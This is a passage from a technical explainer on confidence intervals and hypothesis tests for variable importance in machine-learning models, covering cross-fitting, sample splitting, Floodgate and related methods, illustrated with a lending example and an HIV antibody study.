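When the conditions hold, the error of ψ̂ is an average of one number per person, plus something negligible. The function that gives each person's number is the *influence function*. For unscaled squared-error importance it is

φ(X, Y) = (Y − f0,-s)² − (Y − f0)² − ψ

which is that person's loss difference minus the average loss difference. An applicant from the 10% postcode who defaults has a loss difference of 0.93² − 0.90², or about 0.055, because the full oracle gave a somewhat better warning. One from the same postcode who repays has a loss difference of about −0.005. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 0.0009, and so do the loss differences in the other postcode.

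The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of φ divided by √n. For these applicants that standard deviation is about 0.015, so the lender would need around 1,100 records before the half-width of a 95% interval was as small as the importance itself.

Putting importance on the R-squared scale requires dividing by the variance of the outcome, which the lender also has to estimate. If D is the loss difference and ψ is now the importance on the R-squared scale, the influence function becomes [D − ψ(Y − E[Y])²] / Var(Y). The formula in the appendix of the 2021 paper is mistaken, because the influence function it gives for the importance averages 2ψ, and an influence function must average zero.

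Under slightly stronger smoothness conditions, φ is the *efficient influence function*, so no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples unless the analyst assumes more about the population. An estimator with twice the variance would need twice as many records to give an interval of the same width. A lender that wants a narrower interval can collect more data or make stronger assumptions.

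In *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, Zhang and Gao (2026) study experiments that set several factors independently of one another, such as surveys that show people randomly generated profiles of immigrants. An estimator that uses this known independence never has a larger variance than an estimator that ignores it, and often has a smaller one. The lender can't use such an estimator, since income, debts and postcode are not independent.

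Efficiency also describes only large samples. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour with 200 records or correct the bias of a badly fitted model.

### The algorithm

Cross-fitting scores each model on records that were not used to train it, while still using every record for both training and scoring. For squared error, the procedure of Williamson and colleagues has six steps.

1. Divide the records at random into K folds of about equal size. Five is a common choice.
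2. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, train the full model with all the inputs, then train the reduced model without postcode, surname and occupation.
3. Use both models to predict the outcome of each person in the fold set aside. Record that person's loss difference, Di = (Yi − f̂-s)² − (Yi − f̂)².
4. Average the Di in the fold to get its estimate of the importance. Then average their squared distances from that mean to get its estimate of the variance of φ.
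5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every fold has had its turn. Average the K importances to get ψ̂ and the K variances to get τ².
6. The standard error is τ/√n, and the 95% interval is ψ̂ ± 1.96 τ/√n.

With five folds, this means training ten models for one group of inputs. The five full models each separately estimate the same oracle, and the result uses only the average of their scores, not the score of any single model.

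To measure importance by accuracy, the analyst records whether each prediction was right instead of its squared error in step 3, then subtracts the reduced model's result from the full model's. AUC compares pairs of people, so the analyst calculates it within each fold and uses a different influence function.

In step 2, the analyst can train the reduced model to predict the full model's predictions instead of the outcomes. This works because the reduced oracle is the average of the full oracle among people who have the same values of the remaining inputs.

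Suppose the lender predicts how much each borrower will leave unpaid, in thousands of euros. On 1,000 held-out records, the loss differences have a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error is 0.50/√1,000, or 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.031, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.009 to 0.071. Narrowing the margin to 0.010 would take about 9,600 records.

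The lower end is above zero, but this kind of interval isn't valid when the true importance is zero, so it can't be used to test whether the inputs matter. It also depends on the n^(-1/4) condition. If the reduced model matched its oracle but the full model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.2, the estimates would centre on a value 0.04 too low. The true importance could then easily be 0.08, which is outside the interval, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

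Cross-fitting removes the limit on complexity. The analyst trains each model on the other folds, so the model is fixed relative to the held-out fold, and the remainder r is an average over people not used in training. The variance of r shrinks to zero as the model approaches the oracle, however complex the learner is. A learner may therefore memorise its training data as long as it still predicts new cases well.

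All the other conditions still apply. Both models must approach their oracles faster than n^(-1/4), because evaluating a biased learner on held-out data does not reduce its bias. The score must also be smooth, and the records must be independent draws from the population.

### How the intervals did in simulations

Williamson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true importance of each input. Each record had two independent, normally distributed inputs, X1 and X2. The outcome followed a probit model, equaling 1 with probability Φ(2.5X1 + 3.5X2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000 and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true importance.

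They compared four learners, each with and without five-fold cross-fitting. One was a probit regression, which has exactly the right form. The others were a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input, a random forest, and the Super Learner, which takes a weighted average of several learners and chooses the weights by cross-validation.

With cross-fitting, coverage rose to 95% for all four models as the samples grew. Without it, coverage rose to 95% only for the probit regression and the additive model, and the random forest did worst. For importance measured by AUC, the random forest's intervals without cross-fitting covered the true value at most half of the time at any sample size, and at some sizes they never covered it. More data didn't help, because the bias shrank too slowly.

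The standard error needs to be cross-fitted as well as the estimate. Coverage fell in some cases when the importance estimate was cross-fitted but the standard error came from models scored on their own training data. Another way to get intervals is a bootstrap, which resamples the records many times to see how much the estimate varies. The models can stay fixed during the resampling because their errors affect the estimate only at second order, so the bootstrap takes little computation. Its intervals had similar coverage and were slightly narrower in small samples.

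This was a fairly easy test of the theory, because there were only two inputs and the Super Learner's collection included the probit regression that had generated the data. A harder set of simulations had 50, 100 or 200 inputs, of which only two affected the outcome. With 500 records, the estimates for those two were biased, the bias grew with the number of inputs, and coverage fell. With 3,000 records, performance was about as good as in the simpler setting. Adding correlations between useful and useless inputs made little further difference to performance, although scoring correlated inputs as a group worked better in small samples.

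### Which parts of HIV resist an antibody

The main application in the 2021 paper concerns VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many variants of HIV-1. Two clinical trials had tested whether it prevents infection, and the researchers wanted to know how its effect depends on the virus's proteins. There are thousands of possible features, so they needed to narrow the list before analysing the trials.

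The analysis used data on 611 laboratory viruses made from the blood of people with HIV. The outcome was whether a low concentration of the antibody neutralised half of the virus. The inputs were the geographic region of the infected person and about 800 features of the protein sequence, in 13 groups. A Super Learner estimated the oracles. Its AUC on held-out viruses was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.86. In nine of the ten validation folds, it gave more than 80% of the weight to a single random forest, the kind of learner that had failed without cross-fitting.

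For each group, the researchers tested whether its importance was zero, using a version of the algorithm designed for that purpose. Since there were 13 tests, they required a p-value below 0.05/13, or 0.0038. Five groups had p-values well below this threshold when the researchers measured importance by AUC.

| Group of features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sites that bind CD4, the receptor HIV uses to enter cells | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
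| Sites where VRC01 binds | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sites with enough exposed surface area | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sites for attaching sugar molecules | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result for the CD4 binding sites agrees with laboratory experiments, in which changing those sites altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01.

Each p-value comes from comparing a full model that contained only the region and the group in question with a reduced model that contained only the region. The test therefore shows whether a group adds anything to region, but not whether it adds anything to the other 12 groups.

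The paper's supplement reports an analysis of that second question, with a slightly different outcome variable. Only the VRC01 binding sites passed, with a p-value of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, and only under AUC. The different outcome variable may explain part of the difference in results, but overlap between the groups is a likely reason, since sites that vary with the binding sites carry much of the same information.

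The sample was also small for the number of features. In the simulations with 500 records and up to 200 inputs, intervals for important inputs already contained the true value too rarely. The ranking of the groups is therefore better supported than the size of any group's importance. Williamson and colleagues recommended analysing all the features in secondary analyses of the trials.

### When some outcomes are missing

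The plug-in argument works because the analyst only has to estimate f0, which maximises the score. Some scores also depend on other unknowns that don't maximise the score. Errors in estimating these have a first-order effect on the estimated score, so the analyst has to correct for them.

The lender has this problem with the people it turned away, because it has to fill in their missing outcomes to estimate a model's accuracy for all applicants. It can use the loans it granted to estimate Q(X), the chance that the model's prediction is right for someone with inputs X, and average that estimate over everyone who applied. But any error in the estimate of Q carries over directly into the accuracy estimate.

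The *one-step correction* adds the average of the estimated influence function to the plug-in estimate. For accuracy with missing outcomes, the result is the average over all applicants of

Q̂(X) + (Δ / ĝ(X)) × [C − Q̂(X)]

Here Δ is 1 if the lender granted the loan and 0 if not, ĝ(X) is the estimated probability that an applicant with inputs X gets a loan, and C is 1 if the model's prediction was right and 0 if not. A rejected applicant contributes only Q̂(X). A borrower contributes Q̂(X) plus the difference C − Q̂(X) weighted by 1/ĝ(X). If ĝ(X) is 1/4, the difference counts four times, once for the borrower and three times for similar applicants who were rejected and so have no outcome.

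Two assumptions make this possible, and the lender's own practices could violate either. First, the decision to lend must not depend on anything related to repayment beyond the recorded inputs. A loan officer who relies on impressions from an interview could violate this. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of getting a loan. If the lender refuses everyone in certain postcodes, its records don't show how those people would have repaid.

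Scores for treatment decisions need the same correction. Suppose f decides who receives a drug, and its score is the average health of the population if everyone followed f. Nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug, so the analyst must estimate the missing outcome. Williamson and colleagues prove that the analyst can derive the correction as if the best rule were already known, again because that rule maximises the score. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) uses a one-step correction when the outcome is the time until an event, such as death, that often happens after the study ends.

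Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, argue that one-step estimates can be unstable in small samples, so they repeat the update until it converges. Their method suits a measure that redraws one input given the others and keeps the model fixed. It does not directly apply to measures that retrain a second model, because it needs one consistent description of the population.

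### Extensions and software

Several papers from 2026 build on the framework. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, study which inputs predict who benefits from a treatment. Their measure can differ from one patient to the next, and they test whether it is zero for everybody. *Flexible Inference for Winners* covers the case where analysts estimate many importances and report only the largest, which tend to be large partly by luck. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies the same theorem to yes-or-no outcomes and uses less computation to train the reduced model.

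Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, aim to screen many inputs while limiting the expected share of false alarms among those they select. Standard intrinsic importance requires fitting a full model and another model without each input. They instead keep the full model and replace the input with a constant, such as zero. This avoids refitting but measures a different quantity. In the earlier example where Y = X1 + X2 + noise, replacing X1 with zero raises the oracle's loss by 1 at any correlation below 1, whereas ψ falls towards zero as the correlation rises. The new measure therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a lender would lose by deleting the column.

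Williamson's R package, vimp, implements the standard method. By default, its main function, *cv_vim*, uses five folds, measures importance by R-squared, and fits a Super Learner that combines the lasso, boosted trees and a constant prediction. The analyst can choose other learners or supply held-out predictions from any model, as long as they come from the right folds. The n^(-1/4) condition applies to whatever the analyst picks, and the software can't check whether it holds.

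If the estimated importance is negative, the function reports zero by default. This hides clearly negative values, which would be a useful warning that the full model had fitted badly.

The package can also handle records that are not independent. According to its version history on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages, version 2.3.8 keeps related observations in the same fold and accounts for the relationship between them when calculating standard errors. A lender would need this if some borrowers had taken out several loans, because a model could otherwise be trained on one of a person's loans and scored on another.

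By default, *cv_vim* also scores the full and the reduced model on separate halves of the data. This split widens the confidence intervals, but the manual recommends it in most cases because inference without it is invalid for inputs whose true importance is zero.

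## Certifying that an input matters, and that it does not

The ordinary interval for ψ is valid only if the true importance is above zero. A lender that wants to know whether postcode matters at all can't assume this, and an auditor who hopes to show that postcode doesn't matter is interested in the case where the importance is zero and the interval is not valid.

### Why the interval fails at zero

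Under squared error, removing a group of inputs with zero importance leaves the oracle's predictions unchanged, so f0 and f0,-s are the same function. The difference between their losses is then zero for every observation, and so is the influence function, whose variance sets the width of the interval. The only error left in the estimate comes from the trained models' distance from their oracles. This error is negligible compared with the sampling error when the importance is positive, but not when the importance is zero, because that sampling error disappears.

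Suppose the lender predicts unpaid amounts in thousands of euros, the noise in the outcome has variance 1, and postcode is useless. The lender scores both models on 10,000 held-out records. By chance, or because the tuning suited it less well, the reduced model's mean squared distance from the oracle is 0.010, while the full model's is 0.004. The expected difference in loss is therefore 0.006. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error is only about 0.0024, because the models make similar predictions. The estimate is centred 2.5 standard errors above zero, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the hypothesis that postcode is useless about 80% of the time. If the two distances are swapped, the estimate is centred 2.5 standard errors below zero and the test almost never rejects.

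More data may not help. If δ is the typical distance of the models from the oracle, the bias is proportional to δ² and the standard error to δ/√n. The ratio of bias to standard error is then proportional to δ√n, which grows with n unless δ shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/2). Flexible learners rarely achieve that rate, and the n^(-1/4) condition doesn't require it. Williamson and colleagues warn that the false alarm rate may be uncontrolled or may fall to zero, depending on how the analyst fits the models.

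For simple regression models, when the importance is zero, the estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is distributed as a known combination of chi-squared variables. With flexible learners, the models' errors shrink more slowly and their distribution is unknown. An importance slightly above zero is also a problem, because the estimate then behaves partly as it does at zero and partly as it does when the importance is clearly positive.

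### Scoring the two models on separate records

The repair that Williamson and colleagues propose is to score the full model on one half of the records and the reduced model on the other half. The score of each model still varies from sample to sample in the ordinary way, even if the two oracles are identical. Because the halves contain different people, this variation no longer cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The difference follows a normal distribution in large samples, with a variance that the analyst can estimate:

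ω = η²/n1 + ηs²/n2

Here η² and ηs² are the variances of the influence functions of the full and the reduced score, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of records used to score each model. The test rejects zero importance at the 5% level if the estimated importance exceeds 1.645√ω.

*Sample splitting* in this sense differs from cross-fitting, which keeps a model from being scored on its own training data. An analyst can do both at once. With ten folds, the analyst can use five to score the full model and five to score the reduced one. For each scoring fold, the model is trained on the other nine, so the split reduces the data available for scoring but not for training.

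The price is high. In the earlier example with 1,000 records, the estimated importance was 0.040 and the loss differences had a standard deviation of 0.50, which gave a standard error of 0.016. Now suppose that each model's individual losses have a standard deviation of 1.4. With 500 records in each half, the standard error is

√(1.4²/500 + 1.4²/500) ≈ 0.089

The estimate of 0.040 is less than half a standard error above zero, and the p-value is about 0.33. The variance is 31 times what it was. Halving the number of records for each score accounts for a factor of 2, and the rest comes from scoring the two models on different people. Both models have a large loss on a borrower who unexpectedly loses a job. That loss cancels when both are scored on the same borrower, but not when the borrower is in only one model's half of the data.

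If the true importance is 0.040, the lender would need about 30,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting it. The result also depends on the random split of the records into halves, so two analysts with the same data can get different p-values.

When the score is R-squared, splitting works only if the inputs as a whole have some predictive value, because otherwise the influence function of each score is zero too. In *Floodgate*, Zhang and Janson (2020) worry about this condition in fields such as genomics and the social sciences, where signals may be barely detectable.

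### Testing for more than a negligible importance

With enough records, a valid test will reject zero for an importance too small for anyone to care about. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test the hypothesis that ψ is at most β, where β is a threshold that the analyst chooses from knowledge of the subject. The test rejects this *β-null* if

(v̂ − v̂s − β) / √ω > 1.645

where v̂ and v̂s are the scores of the full and the reduced model. Sample splitting is still necessary, because zero is one of the values the hypothesis allows.

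Suppose the lender decides that an importance of up to 0.02 is negligible. With 100,000 records and the same estimate of 0.040, the standard error is 0.0089 and the test statistic is 2.26, so the lender can reject the hypothesis that the importance is negligible. Equivalently, it can calculate a 95% lower confidence bound, 0.040 − 1.645 × 0.0089 = 0.025, and certify that the importance is above any threshold lower than 0.025. The test rejects a threshold when it lies outside the one-sided interval that starts at the lower bound. Williamson and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that rejection means zero is inside this interval.

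The lender can't use the same test to certify that postcode is negligible, because a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was small. With 1,000 records the test doesn't reject zero importance, yet the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.19, almost five times the estimate. To certify that the importance is at most β, the lender needs an upper bound below β. With 100,000 records the upper bound is 0.055, which is below a threshold of 0.06. But that bound assumes that both models are close to their oracles, and this assumption is hard to avoid for an upper bound.

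### Other ways to widen the interval

Verdinelli and Wasserman knew of three repairs for the problem at zero and considered all of them ad hoc. They describe sample splitting as one of infinitely many ways to write ψ as a sum of two quantities that don't degenerate, which in effect adds noise of order n^(-1/2) to the estimate. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) add such noise directly. They draw a random number, multiply it by c/√n, and choose c by permuting the data many times until the false alarm rate is right, which takes a lot of computation.

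Verdinelli and Wasserman propose extending each end of the ordinary interval by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. This adds no randomness. If the importance is well above zero, the ordinary interval was already valid, and the extension makes it slightly too wide. If the importance is close to zero, the estimate varies by much less than 1/√n, so the extra margin covers the error.

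In the example with 1,000 records, an outcome with a standard deviation of 1.2 adds 0.038 to each side. The interval of 0.009 to 0.071 becomes −0.029 to 0.109, which is much narrower than the one from sample splitting. However, the margin depends on the units. If the lender records amounts in euros rather than thousands of euros, the importance grows by a factor of a million but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of a thousand, so the same rule barely widens the interval. Any positive multiple of 1/√n gives valid coverage in the limit, but with 1,000 records the choice of multiple determines whether the interval includes zero.

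All three repairs make the interval wider than ideal near zero. For a model with a known form, an ideal interval would have a width proportional to 1/n at zero and 1/√n away from it, and would keep its coverage in between. With 10,000 records, those widths would be roughly 0.0001 and 0.01. In 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman called constructing such an interval an unsolved problem. *Zipper* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recovers some of the lost precision by letting the two sets of scoring records partly overlap, but the width is still of order 1/√n.

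### A lower bound from any model

Everything so far requires the trained models to approach their oracles at a certain rate. Zhang and Janson's method, Floodgate, gives lower bounds without this requirement. It instead requires the analyst to know how the input of interest is distributed among people whose other inputs are the same.

Let μ be any model trained on separate data, which they call the working model. Floodgate uses the quantity

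F(μ) = E[Cov(f0(X), μ(X) | X-s)] / √E[Var(μ(X) | X-s)]

The numerator measures how much the working model and the oracle vary together when s changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The unscaled ψ is E[Var(f0(X) | X-s)], so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the numerator is at most √ψ times the denominator. F(μ) therefore never exceeds √ψ, and it equals √ψ if the working model is the oracle. This means that a lower confidence bound for F(μ) is also a lower confidence bound for √ψ, however poor μ is.

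The analyst doesn't need the oracle to estimate the numerator, because it equals E[Y(μ(X) − E[μ(X) | X-s])]. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train μ on one part of the records and set it aside.
2. For each remaining record, draw several new values of s from its known distribution given the other inputs. Run μ on the altered records, and calculate the mean and the variance of its predictions.
3. Multiply the person's outcome by the difference between μ's prediction on the original record and that mean.
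4. Average these products over all the records and divide by the square root of the average variance. Subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% lower bound for √ψ, and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Zhang and Janson proved that this bound is valid up to an error that shrinks like n^(-1/2), if the outcomes and predictions don't have very heavy tails. Even two new draws per record worked nearly as well as an unlimited number.

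For example, if three equally common postcodes have true default rates of 4%, 7% and 10% among otherwise identical applicants, the unscaled importance of postcode is 0.0006. A working model that predicts 5%, 5% and 8% doesn't distinguish the first two postcodes. F(μ)² is then 0.00045, so with enough data the lender could certify up to three quarters of the true importance. A model that predicts 5.0%, 5.0% and 5.3% gives the same result, because multiplying the model's response to s by a positive constant doesn't change F(μ)². Adding any function of the other inputs doesn't change it either, so an additive error in the effect of income doesn't matter. A model that ranks the postcodes in the opposite order gives a valid but uninformative bound of zero.

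The bound also remains valid when the true importance is zero, and Floodgate doesn't require the inputs as a whole to predict anything. A better working model brings the bound closer to the true importance but doesn't affect its validity.

The difficulty is knowing the distribution of s given the other inputs. In a randomised experiment, the researchers chose it themselves. Genomics has good models of how genetic variants occur together, and Zhang and Janson applied Floodgate to platelet counts in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. In other settings, an analyst can estimate the distribution from records without outcomes. A lender has such records for loans that are still running, but would typically need many more of these than records of completed loans for accurate coverage.

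If the estimated distribution is wrong, the lower bound may be too high. Zhang and Janson showed that a poor working model offers some protection, because F(μ) is then well below √ψ, which leaves room for error. This protection disappears when the importance is zero, so a badly estimated distribution can then make a useless input look important.

### Why an upper bound needs assumptions

The lender can put an upper bound on the unscaled ψ without knowing any distribution. The full oracle's loss can't be negative, so the unscaled ψ is at most the reduced oracle's loss. Any reduced model's average loss is at least as large, so it is also an upper bound. The lender can estimate that average from held-out records and add a margin for sampling error.

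But this bound includes all the noise in the outcome. If the reduced model's average loss on the 1,000 records is 1.04, the upper confidence bound is about 1.11. The lender has then certified only that the removed inputs can't explain more than the reduced model's total error.

Zhang and Janson's Theorem 2.4 limits how tight an upper bound can be without assumptions about how the outcome depends on the inputs. For continuous inputs, a valid upper bound must exceed the true importance by at least the irreducible noise, E[Var(Y | X)], except in a small share of samples. This holds even if the exact distribution of the inputs is known. For example, if the noise is 0.6 and the true importance is zero, a valid 95% upper bound is at least 0.6 in at least 95% of samples.

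To see why, suppose the lender wants to certify that income is unimportant. Repayments vary among borrowers with nearly the same inputs. This variation may be noise, in which case income could have zero importance. Or repayments may be an exact but extremely jagged function of the inputs, which jumps whenever income changes by a fraction of a cent. An oracle that knew this function would predict every repayment perfectly, but only by using income, so the importance of income would be 0.6. If no two borrowers have exactly the same inputs, a finite sample can look the same in both cases. An upper bound that is valid in the second case must therefore be at least 0.6 in the first.

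Zhang and Janson state the theorem for bounds that only have to become valid eventually, as the sample grows, for each population separately. In that form it is false. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the most similar cases, approaches the conditional mean in any population where the outcome has finite variance. The lender could therefore estimate ψ with this method and add 0.01, which would eventually give a valid upper bound only about 0.01 above the truth. But nobody could say how many records that would take, because a more jagged function takes more records to learn. The jagged-function argument does prove the theorem for bounds that have to be valid at a stated sample size in every population, which is what a certificate requires.

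The condition that both models approach their oracles faster than n^(-1/4) rules out the jagged function, which someone may well find absurd and be willing to exclude. This condition allows the ordinary method to give an upper bound of 0.055 in a population where the noise is about 1. The upper bound is then only as trustworthy as the condition, which the lender can't check.

The exception is an outcome without noise. If the inputs completely determine the outcome, E[Var(Y | X)] is zero and the full oracle makes no errors, so the importance of s equals the reduced oracle's loss. Any reduced model's held-out loss gives an upper bound on that importance, and a good reduced model gives a tight one. The score that a fixed model computes from a loan application meets this condition, but loan repayment does not.

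### Tests need assumptions too

Certifying that an input matters, as floodgate's lower bound does, also requires an assumption. Shah and Peters (2020) showed this in *The hardness of conditional independence testing and the generalised covariance measure*. An outcome is *conditionally independent* of an input if the input carries no further information about it once the other inputs are known. They proved that if a test of this hypothesis limits false alarms to 5% in every population with continuous variables, it cannot detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting the hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

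The reason is again that some functions are too intricate to learn. If the distant decimal places of each borrower's income encoded the local house price, house prices would add nothing for an oracle that had the income. But no learner would discover the code from a finite sample, so the data would look the same as data from an ordinary population, where house prices do matter. A test that avoids false alarms in the first population therefore can't detect that house prices matter in the ordinary one.

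Conditional independence implies that ψ is zero, so the result also applies to tests of zero importance. Every useful test therefore rules out some populations by assumption. The sample-splitting test requires its models to come close to their oracles, and Floodgate requires the distribution of the input given the other inputs to be known. For example, someone who knows the distribution of house prices given income, down to the last decimal place, would know about the code.

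### Tests that avoid the split

Shah and Peters also proposed a test called the generalised covariance measure (GCM). The analyst predicts the outcome from the other inputs, predicts the input of interest from the same other inputs, and multiplies the two residuals for each person. If the input is irrelevant, these products average zero. They still vary from person to person in that case, unlike the loss differences, so the test doesn't degenerate or need separate halves of the data. The test requires the product of the two regressions' typical errors to shrink faster than n^(-1/2).

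In the lender's example, suppose the removed input is independent of the others, has variance 1, and has a linear effect with a coefficient of 0.2. Its importance is then 0.04, and with noise of variance 1, the individual losses have a standard deviation of about 1.4, as before. On the same 1,000 records, the average product would be 0.2 with a standard error of 0.033, which puts it six standard errors above zero, compared with less than half a standard error in the sample-splitting test.

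Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare GCM with LOCO, which here means the estimate of ψ without sample splitting. They prove that in a linear model, the estimate's standard deviation divided by its mean is always smaller for GCM than for LOCO. In the example just given, n times the square of this ratio is 27 for GCM and 102 for LOCO.

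But this comparison depends on the scale. LOCO estimates the square of a coefficient, and taking the square root of an estimate halves its relative variability. Taking the square root lowers LOCO's figure to 25.5, slightly better than GCM's, without adding any information. GCM's real advantage is that it stays valid at zero without splitting the data.

GCM can miss an input that matters because it tests only for covariance. If Y = X² + noise and X is symmetric around zero, high and low values of X cancel out and the expected product is zero, even though X explains everything about Y except the noise. Zheng and Raskutti ran simulations with 1,000 observations and 20 inputs, eight of which mattered. GCM missed the two inputs whose effects were a square and a cosine, but found more of the other six than LOCO did. It also took about twice as long as LOCO because it trains two models for each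 input. And a covariance doesn't measure how much accuracy the lender would lose by removing the input.

Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2024) address the blind spot with the *projected covariance measure*. They use part of the data to learn the form of the dependence, such as a quadratic, and then test on the rest whether the outcome's residuals covary with that learned function. This can detect effects that GCM misses, but it reintroduces the need to split the data.

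*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) avoids the split even when the model was trained on all the records. The method makes two copies of each record and changes the input of interest in both. In the first copy, it replaces that input with a prediction from the other inputs plus a randomly chosen residual. In the second, the prediction also uses the outcome. If the input is irrelevant, adding the outcome doesn't improve the prediction, so the two copies have the same distribution and the model is equally likely to do better on either. If the input matters, the model tends to predict the outcome better from the second copy. A standard paired test, such as the Wilcoxon test, then compares the model's losses on the two copies. A poor model makes the test less likely to detect an important input but doesn't cause false alarms.

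The false alarm rate is exact at any sample size if the analyst knows both prediction rules, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two estimated rules stay close for an irrelevant input if the regressions are suitably regularised, but they only conjecture that this closeness is enough to preserve the false alarm rate.

They also ran simulations with 300 records and 50 inputs, in which the repairs for LOCO did badly. The sample-splitting version, whose guarantee holds only in large samples, exceeded its nominal false alarm rate in a linear setting with gradient boosting. The widened intervals detected few of the relevant inputs. Semi-knockoffs controlled the false alarm rate and found more of the relevant inputs, but they produce a p-value or a list of inputs, not a measure of importance.

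### Testing many inputs at once

A lender with 250 inputs might accept some false alarms if they make up a small share of the inputs it flags. The expected value of that share is the *false discovery rate*. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets a cutoff that depends on how many are small.

Wen and colleagues show that this fails badly with p-values from sample splitting. Suppose the lender scores the full model on one half of the records and all the reduced models on the other half. For every useless input, the reduced oracle is the same as the full one, so all of these comparisons measure the same difference between the two halves. If the second half has more borrowers who are hard to predict, every useless input looks important. In simulations, the procedure tended to select either almost every input or none.

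Averages hide this behaviour. With 250 inputs, of which 25 mattered, the procedure had an average false discovery rate of 14.6%, below the target of 20%, and found an average of 16.2% of the relevant inputs. Because 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, it would have produced the same figures by selecting all 250 inputs in 16.2% of the runs and none in the others, and a lender that got the full list would have no reason to trust it.

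As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose dividing the scoring records afresh for each input, so that the chance differences between halves are nearly unrelated from one input to the next. Estimates for useless inputs are symmetric around zero, so a useless input is as likely to fall below minus a given cutoff as above the cutoff. If 40 inputs have estimates above the cutoff and 6 have estimates below minus the cutoff, about 6 of the 40, or 15%, are probably false alarms. The procedure picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this share under the target.

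The table shows the average results of their simulations with 400 observations, a linear model and a target of 20%. A tenth of the inputs mattered. Power is the share of relevant inputs that a procedure found. *Knockoffs* are synthetic copies of the inputs used for comparison, and making them requires a model of how the inputs are distributed.

| Procedure | Power with 50 inputs | Power with 250 inputs | False discovery rate with 250 inputs |
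|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO with Benjamini–Hochberg | 46.7% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| LOCO with a new split for each input | 37.9% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Replacing each input with a constant | 100.0% | 65.5% | 19.3% |
| Knockoffs | 95.2% | 55.1% | 4.4% |

New splits stop the all-or-nothing behaviour, but LOCO then finds almost nothing among 250 inputs. Wen and colleagues' main method replaces each input with a constant and weights the estimates to increase power. It does much better than LOCO and runs about a hundred times faster, but it doesn't measure ψ. Its guarantee also holds only in the limit and requires the number of strongly predictive inputs to grow with the total, so the method may not help a lender that has a dozen inputs and is suspicious only of postcode.

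### After picking the top-ranked inputs

Reports on variable importance often focus on the top-ranked inputs. Those inputs rank high partly because random error raised their estimates, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose the lender measures 20 groups of inputs, each with a true importance of 0.040 and an independent standard error of 0.016. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.070 on average, and its ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value about 40% of the time.

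The simplest protection is to choose the inputs with different data from the data used to compute the bounds. Zhang and Janson point out that an analyst who uses Floodgate can select inputs freely with the records that trained the working model, because the bounds come from the other records. The analyst can also safely look at the bounds and replace the less interesting ones with zero, as long as they report the zeros too, because lowering a lower bound can't make it invalid.

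*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* presents a method that uses all the records for both purposes. To choose the top three groups, the lender draws a set of three at random, with probabilities that strongly favour sets with high estimates. Because the lender set these probabilities, it can calculate how likely any other estimates would have been to lead to the same choice. This gives the distribution of a group's estimate when that group is among those chosen, and therefore a corrected interval. The lender decides in advance how much worse than the true top three its selection may be on average.

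The resulting guarantee applies to the specific groups that were chosen. Many older methods guarantee only that 95% of the intervals for chosen groups will be right on average over all the groups that could have been chosen. Their intervals could be right much less often when one particular group, such as postcode, is chosen. A lender that has to explain why it relies on postcode needs the stronger guarantee.

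In simulations with the R-squared version of ψ, the new intervals had the guaranteed average coverage. Intervals from an established method with the same kind of guarantee were 254% longer when the inputs had similar importance and 134% longer when they were well separated.

The theory behind the new intervals requires dividing each estimate by the standard deviation of its influence function, which is zero for a useless input. The theory therefore applies only when every ranked candidate has some importance, and a lender that lists 20 groups usually can't be sure of that.

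## From the population to one trained model

All of these intervals and tests concern oracle predictors, which nobody has. A lender uses one trained model to decide on applications, and postcode may improve that model's predictions much less than it would improve an oracle's. Under squared error, an exact formula relates the model's gain to the oracle's.

### The gap between trained models and their oracles

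Take a full model f and a reduced model f-s that the lender has already trained. Each model's expected squared error exceeds its oracle's by the average squared distance between the two. Subtracting the full model's excess from the reduced model's gives the identity of Zhao and Williamson again, with ψ in its unscaled form:

refit importance − ψ = E[(f-s − f0,-s)²] − E[(f − f0)²]

Consider again the applicants who default 4% of the time in one postcode and 10% in the other, for whom ψ is 0.0009.

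| Full model's predictions | Reduced model's prediction | Refit importance of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0009 |
| 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0018 |
| 0.05 and 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.0009 |

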